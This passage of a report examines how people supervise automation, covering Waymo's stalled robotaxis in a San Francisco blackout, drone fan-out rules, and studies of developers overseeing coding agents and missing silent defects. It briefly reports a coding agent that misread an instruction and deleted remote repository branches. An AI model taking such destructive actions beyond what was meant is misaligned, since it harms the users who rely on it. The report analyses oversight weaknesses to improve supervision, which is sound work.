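On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an adviser that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog and delayed the answers.

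Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified to city supervisors that the cars coped well early in the blackout and that the problem developed as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back.

Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited. In January, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would not tell the state regulator how many vehicles had stalled. City officials had a number by March, when *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo's filing with the regulator gives the exact count as 1,593 during the peak of the outage. That is about one long stop for every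 four or five dark signals crossed, although the two counts may not cover the same hours. Waits of two minutes or more are a severe failure for a service that normally answers within seconds.

Waymo also told the regulator that over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that people retrieved the rest by hand. Most of the cars that drove on had probably waited for a remote adviser's answer first, because the regulator counts a stoppage only if the car cannot proceed without outside help, which includes remote advice.

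Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 cars are driving in the blackout and each sends a request after every minute of driving. Seventy advisers who take 30 seconds per request can give 140 answers a minute, so a queue forms, and each car gets one answer every 4.3 minutes and stands still for about three-quarters of the time. To remove the queue by hiring, the company would need at least 200 advisers on duty. If it changed the software so that each car sent a request only every ten minutes, the original 70 would be busy about 40% of the time.

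Waymo chose to change the software. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is probably the right remedy, since no company will keep hundreds of people on duty for a rare blackout. But the cars will make more of these decisions with nobody checking them, so Waymo needs evidence that the checks seldom corrected mistakes. Its records of past confirmations should provide it.

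Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Fortune that the outage was an "operational management failure". That seems fair, because the cars could cross most dark junctions but the company kept sending them out after the advisers had fallen behind. Zoox said in its reply to Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and, if they are too busy, can bring in more people, move work to another centre or offer fewer rides. Offering fewer rides is the most dependable of these if every centre is busy, but it works only if the company does it before a queue forms, because cars already waiting at junctions still need answers.

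People outside the company needed its staff too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, noted in a summary of the March hearing that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow advice. An operator should therefore keep some staff for the hotline alone, even if they have little to do on most days.

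Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. Advisers who take one request at a time from a shared pool cannot easily do this, because nobody is responsible for the whole street. The same problem arose in DARPA's swarm exercise.

A car stopped in a junction is not in a safe fallback state, even if it is in no danger itself. San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos". Cummings told Reuters that the outage shows the need to regulate remote operations (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). A rule on the number of cars per adviser would not have helped much, because a ratio that was acceptable at noon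 was unworkable by evening. It would be better to require companies to show what their fleet does when every car in a city sends a request within the same few minutes.

### Small drones and drone wingmen

Aviation rules start from one pilot per aircraft. In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules covers drones under 55 pounds, and section 107.35 forbids one person to pilot more than one at a time. A company can apply for a waiver, but it must show the FAA that its pilots can safely fly several drones under the conditions it proposes. In effect, it has to justify a fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can handle, for its own drones and kind of work.

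Part 107 also generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which is impractical for a delivery service. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would put more responsibility on the company, with an operations supervisor in overall charge and flight coordinators overseeing the flights. An operator should check whether a final version is in force, and what it requires, before planning its staffing around the proposal.

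Supervising drones is harder for fighter pilots because they must also fly their own aircraft. The US Air Force plans to pair them with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that would fly alongside as wingmen. It has ordered two designs into production and hopes to have them in service around the end of the decade. It is still unclear how many drones each pilot will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight.

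At a conference in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" that keeps them from doing everything required of them in real time. Connecting the drones could make this worse, because each would add its own sensor data. He wants the decisions left to the pilot to be simple and largely intuitive, and compared the ideal control system to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

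Cropsey gave no measurements, so his warning does not show whether three drones are too many or eight are manageable. The laboratory studies of fan-out don't show this either, because their participants sat safely at a desk with no aircraft of their own to fly. His concern is still credible, because a pilot in combat may need to attend to every drone just when flying takes the most attention, much as Waymo's cars all needed advisers at once.

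Simplicity also has a drawback, as it did for the Patriot crews with their icons. A pilot who sees only "hostile aircraft, attack?" can decide quickly but has almost no way to notice that the drone has misidentified its target. Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators before it risks lives. The simulations should include drones that report wrong identifications with high confidence, and should record how often pilots notice these errors as the number of drones rises from one to eight.

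## Supervising software agents

The supervisor of a software agent usually has far more time than a fighter pilot or a safety driver. An agent that writes code or prepares a report typically works for a while and then delivers a finished text. A mistake normally does no harm until somebody deploys the code, sends the report or acts on it, so the supervisor can spend an hour reading the text first if necessary.

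A software agent can make a mistake without any sign that something is wrong. A program with a faulty calculation still runs, and a letter that misstates a contract can read as smoothly as a correct one. The supervisor's time budget for taking over starts at the first sign of failure, which may be a customer's complaint. The supervisor therefore has to look for mistakes in work that appears complete.

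An agent's errors are harder to find in some kinds of work than in others. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in software surface quickly and that other programs can check for them. Legal work needs to be assessed by a qualified practitioner. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programmers, so it may overstate how easily people can catch errors in office work.

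Some actions also leave no time for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents involving coding agents at the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Reviewing the finished work would not have prevented the deletion.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work, review the result, or let the agent run without checking (set-and-forget operation).

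| Arrangement | Load on the person | What it can prevent | Typical lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Frequent short interruptions | A harmful action | Approving without reading |
| Watch live | Continuous reading | Time lost on a stuck or misdirected agent | Skimming or looking away |
| Review the finished work | Long spells of concentration | Use of a faulty result | Taking a passed test as proof |
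| Let the agent run | Almost none until something fails | Nothing | Learning of the error from whoever it harmed |

By default, Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic says that users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. A careful person would also accept most requests from an agent that is usually right, so the 93% figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Showing that users were careless would require knowing how many requests they should have refused.

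The workload still makes carelessness likely. According to a later usage analysis by Anthropic, people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. At a hypothetical rate of one request every two minutes, a person would receive 600 requests a week. Spending 30 seconds on each would take five hours, a quarter of the working time, and the person would refuse only about one request in 14.

Watching live avoids these interruptions, but few people seem to do it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced programmers, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. They noticed trouble from indirect cues, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one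 developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The researchers suggest that live watching seemed unnecessary because these developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents' speed also makes live watching difficult. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, so a person who tries to follow all of it will fall behind within seconds.

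The developers discussed review more than any other kind of supervision. Some read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. But they found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they found a mistake and told the agent to fix it, they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

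- they checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it;
- they took passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The last of these is the most worrying, because people check the least when they are least able to spot a mistake by chance. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of that language.

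The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to examine completely, rather than as laziness. That fairly describes why people use them, but the interviews cannot show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers who now give agents longer tasks may work differently.

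### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides usage figures on a much larger scale. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

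Anthropic interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The figures fit both descriptions, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

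The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Turns without approvals may also involve more work, which gives the person more chances to step in. And people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from those who gave up after ten even when they started.

In about a third of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, people had already received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A person can notice most of these things while the agent works, so the interruption rate is weak evidence about errors hidden in a finished result.

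Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This request-driven supervision helps when an instruction is vague or a password is missing, but not when the agent has misunderstood the task without showing any sign of doubt. Anthropic cautions that the agent may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

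These figures all come from the company that sells the product, and the company used its own model to sort the reasons for stopping and interrupting. The figures describe how people supervise but don't measure whether they supervise well.

### Mistakes that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how well people find mistakes that give no signal. The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular AI users, who checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well so far. Some did so deliberately, while others realised only after a failure, like the person whose AI cited an article that did not exist.

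The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read it, change it, run it on examples or question the agent. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. Programmers could hand in code only if it passed an automatic check, and both the correct code and the silently defective code passed. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

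One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Another case had no usable result. The researchers traced what happened in each case.

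| How far the programmer got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after checking for a specific problem | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

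Programmers did more than the minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so inaction does not explain most of the misses. In two-thirds of the misses, the programmer never checked for a specific problem. One of the general checks was to ask the same agent to "check the code", which left the agent, rather than the programmer, to decide what could be wrong.

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether their work was correct. They rated how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements, and in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. On one task, only one person in 12 fixed the defect, yet average confidence was 4.1. A manager will therefore learn little by asking whether a programmer is happy with the code. A programmer's rating of how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same programmer's other ratings.

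Programming skill seemed to matter more than practice with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did. The apparent importance of programming skill fits Bainbridge's concern that automation can take away the practice people need to supervise it, although the experiment did not test whether using agents had weakened anyone's skills.

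Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that they would have found the missed defects with five more minutes of checking.

Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and some said this made them more suspicious. Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, even though participants had just seen their results.

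### After a visible failure

Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

The counts are too small to establish this. The 11 cases come from just six people, so one or two weak programmers could account for much of the difference. One more success would have doubled the rate from 9% to 18%. The totals are also off by one case. The paper elsewhere gives a 40% success rate (14 of 35) for silent defects that came after a visible failure, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13.

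The explanation also seems incomplete. Programmers resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If renewed attention simply faded, they should have returned to about that rate and resolved four of the 11, but they resolved only one. This suggests that chance or differences between people also played a part. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. It justifies a larger experiment but is not enough to decide how often supervisors should see a failure.

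The 39% figure is more reliable, but it doesn't estimate how many defects programmers miss at work. It depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. One participant said they made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, which would make the result too pessimistic. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people whose agents are nearly always right may check less than these programmers did.

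### Keeping up with several agents

While one agent works, its supervisor has time to start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who often ran several agents at once. Eight of them ran three sessions at a time, the most common setup, and the developers' usual maximums ranged from three to eight. They divided the work so that agents would not change the same files, kept notes on each session and arranged their windows so that they could see every agent.

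Developers absorbed in one session still missed requests from agents in others, and later found those agents waiting for answers. They also forgot what they had told each agent to do, so every switch took extra time, as it does for people who supervise several drones.

The researchers built a display to deal with these problems. Before the work starts, it shows which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same file. While the agents run, it shows whether each one is working, has finished or needs an answer, and briefly summarizes what it has done. In an experiment, 16 developers worked on two sets of six coding tasks for up to 20 minutes each, one set with the display and one without.

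| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 | 14 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of keeping track, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

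Every row shows a clear improvement except the last two, control and redirection, where the changes were small enough to be chance. With 16 developers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit in these two, but the changes it measured were far smaller than the gain in noticing when an agent needed attention. When asked which arrangement made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the display and three chose working without it.

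The experiment measured how much work people completed. Developers did not have to review the code, and the researchers checked that each completed task corresponded to a real change but not whether the change contained mistakes. The extra one and a half tasks could therefore include extra defects. The display also combined planning, notes and monitoring, so nobody can tell which part helped most.

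A display that labels an agent's work "completed" in green helps developers see which agent needs attention, but it may discourage them from reading or testing the work, which they must do to verify it. One developer said that with the display he tended to keep moving forward and was less likely to inspect the work deeply. Others said that tracking the sessions by hand had forced them to remember what each agent was doing. The display saved them that effort, but they knew less about the code when they had to step in.

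The fan-out formula shows why a better display has limited effect when people review properly. If an agent works for 20 minutes on each task and needs 2 minutes of instructions and answers, one developer can keep 11 agents busy (20 / 2 + 1). If the developer also spends 10 minutes checking each result, the fan-out falls to 2.7 (20 / 12 + 1).

If a display halves the two minutes, the fan-out rises from 11 to 21 without checking, but only from 2.7 to 2.8 with checking. A company that judges the display by how many agents each person can run will see the largest gains among people who don't check the results.

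### Choosing what to review

Nobody can carefully check everything several agents produce, and trying would often waste time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public interface appear irreversible. By that estimate, a person who approves every action would check about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving everything. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise want people to match their checking to the task, since constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating.

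An invented example shows how much this can save. Suppose agents deliver 100 results a week, and ten of them affect something serious, such as payments. One result in ten contains a defect. A defect causes 100 units of harm in a serious result and 1 unit in a minor one. A careful check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of defects, while skimming takes 2 minutes and catches 30%.

| Plan | Minutes a week | Expected harm left |
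|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 109 |
| Skim everything | 200 | 76 |
| Check the ten serious results, skim 50 others, skip 40 | 200 | 28 |
| The same, but with half of the serious results mistaken for minor ones | 200 | 59 |
| Check everything carefully | 1,000 | 22 |

Selective review prevents almost as much harm as checking everything and takes a fifth of the time. It works better than skimming even when the supervisor misjudges half of the serious results, but those mistakes double the harm that remains. The supervisor should therefore sort results by what a defect could damage rather than by how good the work looks.

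The same reasoning applies to approvals. In the mode that Anthropic describes, Claude Code edits files inside a project without requesting approval, because the user can review and undo those changes later. Another program checks riskier actions first. Anthropic says that this does not replace careful human review of high-stakes work. Some supervision can also happen before the agent starts, through limits that remain in force when nobody is paying attention. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and several divided work into small pieces that were easier to check.

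Approving an agent's work without reading it is harder to defend. It takes time and prevents almost nothing. It can also do harm, because a colleague who sees an approved change may skip their own check. If a person cannot review a result properly, marking it as unreviewed is safer, because other people then know to test it before relying on it.

Being able to intervene is not enough to catch silent defects either, because nothing prompts the person to act. For serious results, somebody has to decide beforehand what could be wrong and test for it, as the programmers who tried a charge and an equal refund did. If a team has time to test ten serious results a week and its agents produce 30, the other 20 are effectively unsupervised. The team should run fewer agents on serious work, or decide whether it would accept those 20 from a system that nobody was watching.

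## Keeping the supervisor engaged

A programmer testing an agent's work for a particular defect has a definite task, but someone watching a car or a chemical plant that is running well usually doesn't. Telling that person to pay attention has little lasting effect. The owner can change the job instead, but the right change depends on the problem. A person with too little to do needs different help from one who is too busy or one who has stopped believing the alarms.

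*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorted the possible remedies into six areas and looked for these in 34 papers on supervising drones, power plants, aircraft and other systems. Three raters chose the area that best matched each paper's recommendations, and could add further choices. For each area, the table shows the number of papers for which at least one rater made it a first or second choice.

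| Remedy | Example | Papers, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the supervisory role | Let people drive until the car needs no supervision | 2 |
| Reduce the amount of supervision | Hand control back to the driver at intervals | 20 |
| Make the job feel less like supervision | Let the car and driver steer together | 6 |
| Train, select or reward people | Give points for careful driving | 15 |
| Support the person's thinking | Show what the automation is doing | 30 |
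| Use information from the surroundings | Show how the gap to the next car is changing | 23 |

These counts show what researchers recommend, which may differ from what works. They are also rough, because all three raters made the same first choice for only six papers. Removing the role probably scored so low because the searches were for papers on "keeping" engagement or attention, and such papers would seldom argue for removing it.

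In a study that Cabrall and colleagues cite, researchers filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They concluded that a person should either drive or have no part in the driving. Removing the supervisor's role would deal with every fault discussed below, so an owner should consider it before trying anything else. The drawback is that manual control would continue to cause harm until automation can run alone.

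### Leaving part of the task with the person

A supervisor with too little to do may stay more alert if the designer leaves them a real part of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots steered along a path, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and attacked ground targets. With full automation of the targeting, the computer found, identified and fired at each target. With partial automation, the computer still found and identified the targets, but the pilot fired the weapon.

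The pilots responded to abnormal lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept control of the weapon release, and in 3.81 seconds when the computer did everything. This is surprising, because they were faster even though they had more to do. Hancock takes the result as support for leaving the final decision with the pilot.

A more mundane explanation is that full automation gave pilots an extra task. To make sure they watched the computer, Hancock told them he would ask afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly, and keeping count may have slowed them down. Pilots also steered most accurately with full automation. Neither form of automation significantly changed their monitoring times compared with doing everything by hand, and their workload ratings did not differ either.

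The trials lasted four to six minutes, with about one target a minute, so they don't show what happens after two quiet hours. They do suggest that automating the last piece of a task may not free attention for other tasks. An owner who leaves work with the supervisor for this reason should choose work that makes the supervisor look at the state of the system, because people can soon learn to press a button every few minutes without thinking.

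The owner can also hand a whole task back to the supervisor at intervals. In a 1996 experiment that Cabrall and colleagues describe, people monitored an automated task better after they had done it by hand for a while. Another team switched control between the person and the automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Performance was better with shorter cycles, but people had to work harder, and the team warned that very short cycles are disruptive.

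The timing of these handovers also matters. In a driving simulator, researchers compared returning control to drivers on a fixed schedule with returning it when they had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better on the fixed schedule. A driver who is looking away is poorly prepared to take the wheel, so the car should give a warning before it returns control.

Another option is haptic shared control, in which the driver and the car steer together. The car applies a force to the steering wheel that the driver can follow or resist. One simulator study found that this improved safety and made steering less variable. The driver never stops steering, so no takeover is needed, but the driver is not free to do anything else.

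Donald Norman has suggested making a well-controlled car feel loose and wobbly, so that its driver takes more care. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of approach is arguably deceptive. It might also stop working once drivers learned that the car was under control despite the wobble.

### Chimes and questions

When supervisors lose attention during a slow job, a reminder might bring it back. Cummings's research group took this idea from the runner-up in an earlier four-hour study, who did well by returning to the task periodically. Mkrtchyan and colleagues used a doorbell-like chime to try to produce the same habit in nine students. Each student supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours on two different days, once with the chimes and once without. The chimes became more and less frequent in a preset pattern, regardless of what the student was doing.

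The chimes did not significantly change how students divided their attention. Scores tended to be lower with the chimes, though this could be chance. Some students were confused when the system prompted them to pay attention while they were already working. There was also little distraction to reduce, since these students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in the earlier study.

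The suggestion that chimes help distracted people rests on one student. He was the most distracted of the nine in the sessions with chimes, and his attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, but only because the others did worse with chimes. His own score was higher without them, though practice may explain that, since he had the chimes in his first session.

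A chime that sounds regardless of what supervisors are doing will often interrupt those who are already paying attention. It would be better to sound it only after the supervisor has not looked at the screen or touched the controls for some time, such as five minutes if a fault takes ten to become dangerous.

Unlike a chime, a question gives the supervisor something to think about. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tested questions in *Situation Awareness Prompts*. At Delft University of Technology, eight staff and students watched an automated system direct simulated air traffic. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer. The easier questions were mostly about the current traffic, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The harder ones often required looking ahead, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake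 another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm signaled that the automation had failed, and the participant took over.

Participants' workload ratings jumped at the takeover, but less so after a long period of answering the harder questions. This may be partly because the harder questions had raised their workload before the failure. The type of question had no significant effect on how far apart participants kept the aircraft or how many commands they gave. Nobody let two aircraft get too close in any condition, so the experiment could hardly have shown a gain in safety.

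Every participant answered questions throughout, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of prompt is better than none. It also did not test whether people notice silent failures, because an alarm announced every failure. Participants found some of the harder questions unclear and guessed the answers. Kim and colleagues think the tool may be too distracting for a working control room but could be useful in training, to teach people what to look at. That seems right, although a few questions might also be worth trying during quiet hours if they stop when the work picks up.

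### Checking the driver's hands and eyes

Cars can check for some signs of inattention. Cabrall and colleagues compared systems from seven carmakers, released around 2017, that steered and controlled speed while the driver supervised. The most common check used sensors that detected the driver's touch or turning force on the steering wheel. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver, and Infiniti's system did not appear to respond to inattention at all.

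Tesla had the longest sequence of warnings. It began with a message to hold the wheel. The border of the display started to pulse after 2 seconds, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds the car announced that automatic steering would be unavailable for the rest of the drive and began to slow down. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 450 metres between the first message and the first beep. Such warnings may discourage long periods of inattention, but they are too slow to help when the driver has only a few seconds to respond to a hazard.

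A hand on the wheel shows that a driver could steer at once, but not that they have seen anything. A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone, but not one looking at the road and thinking about something else. In the Tempe crash, the operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, and the car had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it. An alert after three seconds of looking down would have left her about 1.6 seconds to look up, recognise the pedestrian and brake. An alert after two seconds would have left about 2.6 seconds, but would also go off more often when drivers glanced at the dashboard.

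An attention check that makes drivers look at the road more may still not prevent many crashes. To find out, researchers need to compare crash rates per mile driven with the automation on, in similar cars with and without the check. Comparing new models with old ones could be misleading, because the new ones may also have better emergency brakes. Researchers should also look for side effects. Drivers might assume they are paying enough attention because they get no alert, or use the automation on roads where they would otherwise have driven themselves.

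### Breaks and rotation

Monitoring can show that a supervisor's attention is fading, but the person may still need a rest. Many cars already suggest one after a certain time or distance. Cabrall and colleagues propose a similar timer for supervised automation, with intervals chosen for supervising instead of ordinary driving. A car has no relief crew, so when the time is up the driver would have to stop or drive by hand. Driving by hand would give the driver a break from supervising and some practice.

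In a control room, a supervisor can switch to a different kind of work. Planning maintenance for an hour after an hour of watching changes the demands on them without leaving them idle. Moving to another screen where faults are just as rare changes those demands very little.

Information can also get lost each time supervisors change. The outgoing supervisor should stay long enough to explain anything unusual, and the owner should stagger the changes so that not everyone in the room is new at once. If a fault is developing, the change should wait, unless the person on duty is too tired to deal with it.

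### Automation that adapts

Some supervisors have too much to do at one moment and too little at another. With adaptive automation, the machine does more or less of the work as conditions change. It works in four steps:

1. The system measures the person, their performance or the situation. It might record pupil size, missed signals or the phase of a flight.
2. It compares the result with a limit, and crossing the limit triggers a change.
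3. It takes over a task if the person has too much to do, or gives one back if they have too little.
4. It tells the person what has changed, or requests their consent first.

Suppose a pilot is busy 85% of the time and the radio accounts for 20 percentage points of that. The upper limit is 80%, so the system takes over the radio and the pilot's workload falls to 65%. If the lower limit were 70%, the system would immediately give the radio back, workload would return to 85%, and the radio would keep switching between the pilot and the system. The lower limit therefore has to be somewhat below 65%.

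Measuring the person is difficult because the signals are noisy and differ between people. Using the situation as the trigger avoids this problem, but the same situation may overwhelm a novice and bore an expert.

In *Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed published research, consulted experts and visited a nuclear plant designer that was developing adaptive systems. They found that adaptive automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. Limited research suggested that it also helped people recognise failures and recover from them. The systems worked better when they followed rules of etiquette like those of a human crew, which might include not interrupting someone during an urgent task. But designers and reviewers had little detailed guidance on how to build or assess these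 systems.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied how the system should hand over tasks and what it should show the pilot (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). Twenty-four Army aviators used a desktop simulator to track a target, manage fuel, respond to lights and set radios, all at the same time. The software estimated workload from the tasks in progress at each moment, not from measurements of the aviators, so the study did not test whether a system can detect a person's workload.

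With voluntary handoff, the software suggested automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoff, it made the change and the aviator had no say. Each aviator tried both methods for ten minutes with an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits, and for ten minutes without it. The table gives the average results.

| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
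|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoff without the panel. The evidence for voluntary handoff is fairly good, since aviators understood the situation better when they decided on the handoff themselves, with or without the panel. Part of this gain may come from the test, which included a question about which tasks the system had recently automated. People who work the switches themselves should find that easier to remember.

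The case against the panel is weaker. Vogl and colleagues combined many measures and concluded that the panel raised workload and made events harder to anticipate. But workload ratings were nearly the same in all four conditions, and average anticipation and multitasking scores were higher with the panel. This study therefore doesn't justify removing such a panel.

Aviators also spent less time looking at automated tasks when handoff was voluntary, most clearly in the fuel task. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. However, the automation was designed to perform at only about 80% on most tasks, so closer watching might have caught errors. Voluntary handoff may help people understand what is happening but also make them check less.

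If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the automation may have to act without waiting for the crew's consent and provide an explanation afterwards. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoff for such emergencies and give the crew a quick way to take control back.

### Showing state and intention

The Army panel mainly showed aviators an estimate of their own workload. Supervisors more often need to see what the system is doing and what it will do next. Cabrall and colleagues describe a display for adaptive cruise control that continuously showed the gap to the car ahead, how quickly the gap was changing and the time to collision. Drivers could see when the system was approaching its limits, and the display's designers found this beneficial.

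A car can also show its limits through its movement. In another simulator study, how tightly the car kept to the centre of the lane depended on how capable its automation was, and this affected how much drivers trusted it. The looser steering gave drivers accurate information, unlike the wobble that Norman proposed.

Showing the system's next action can reveal mistakes that the system has not detected. When the software has misunderstood the scene, a fault light stays off, but a display of the planned path might show the car continuing straight ahead while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The driver still has to compare the display with the road, and each extra display leaves less time for looking at the road. A clear picture of progress can also make people less inclined to check the work itself, as with displays for coding agents.

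### Alarms that are nearly always false

An alarm can alert a supervisor who is not looking at anything, provided they still take alarms seriously. Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 hours, and its alarm detects every failure but also goes off falsely once every 10 hours. Only about one in 101 alarms is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the supervisor spends more than eight hours checking alarms for every failure found. A supervisor of ten such systems would get a false alarm about once an hour.

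A supervisor who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time. More training is unlikely to change this assumption for long, because the supervisor sees more evidence for it on each shift. The owner has to reduce the number of false alarms, even if the alarm then misses some failures. The invented figures below cover 10,000 hours and ten failures.

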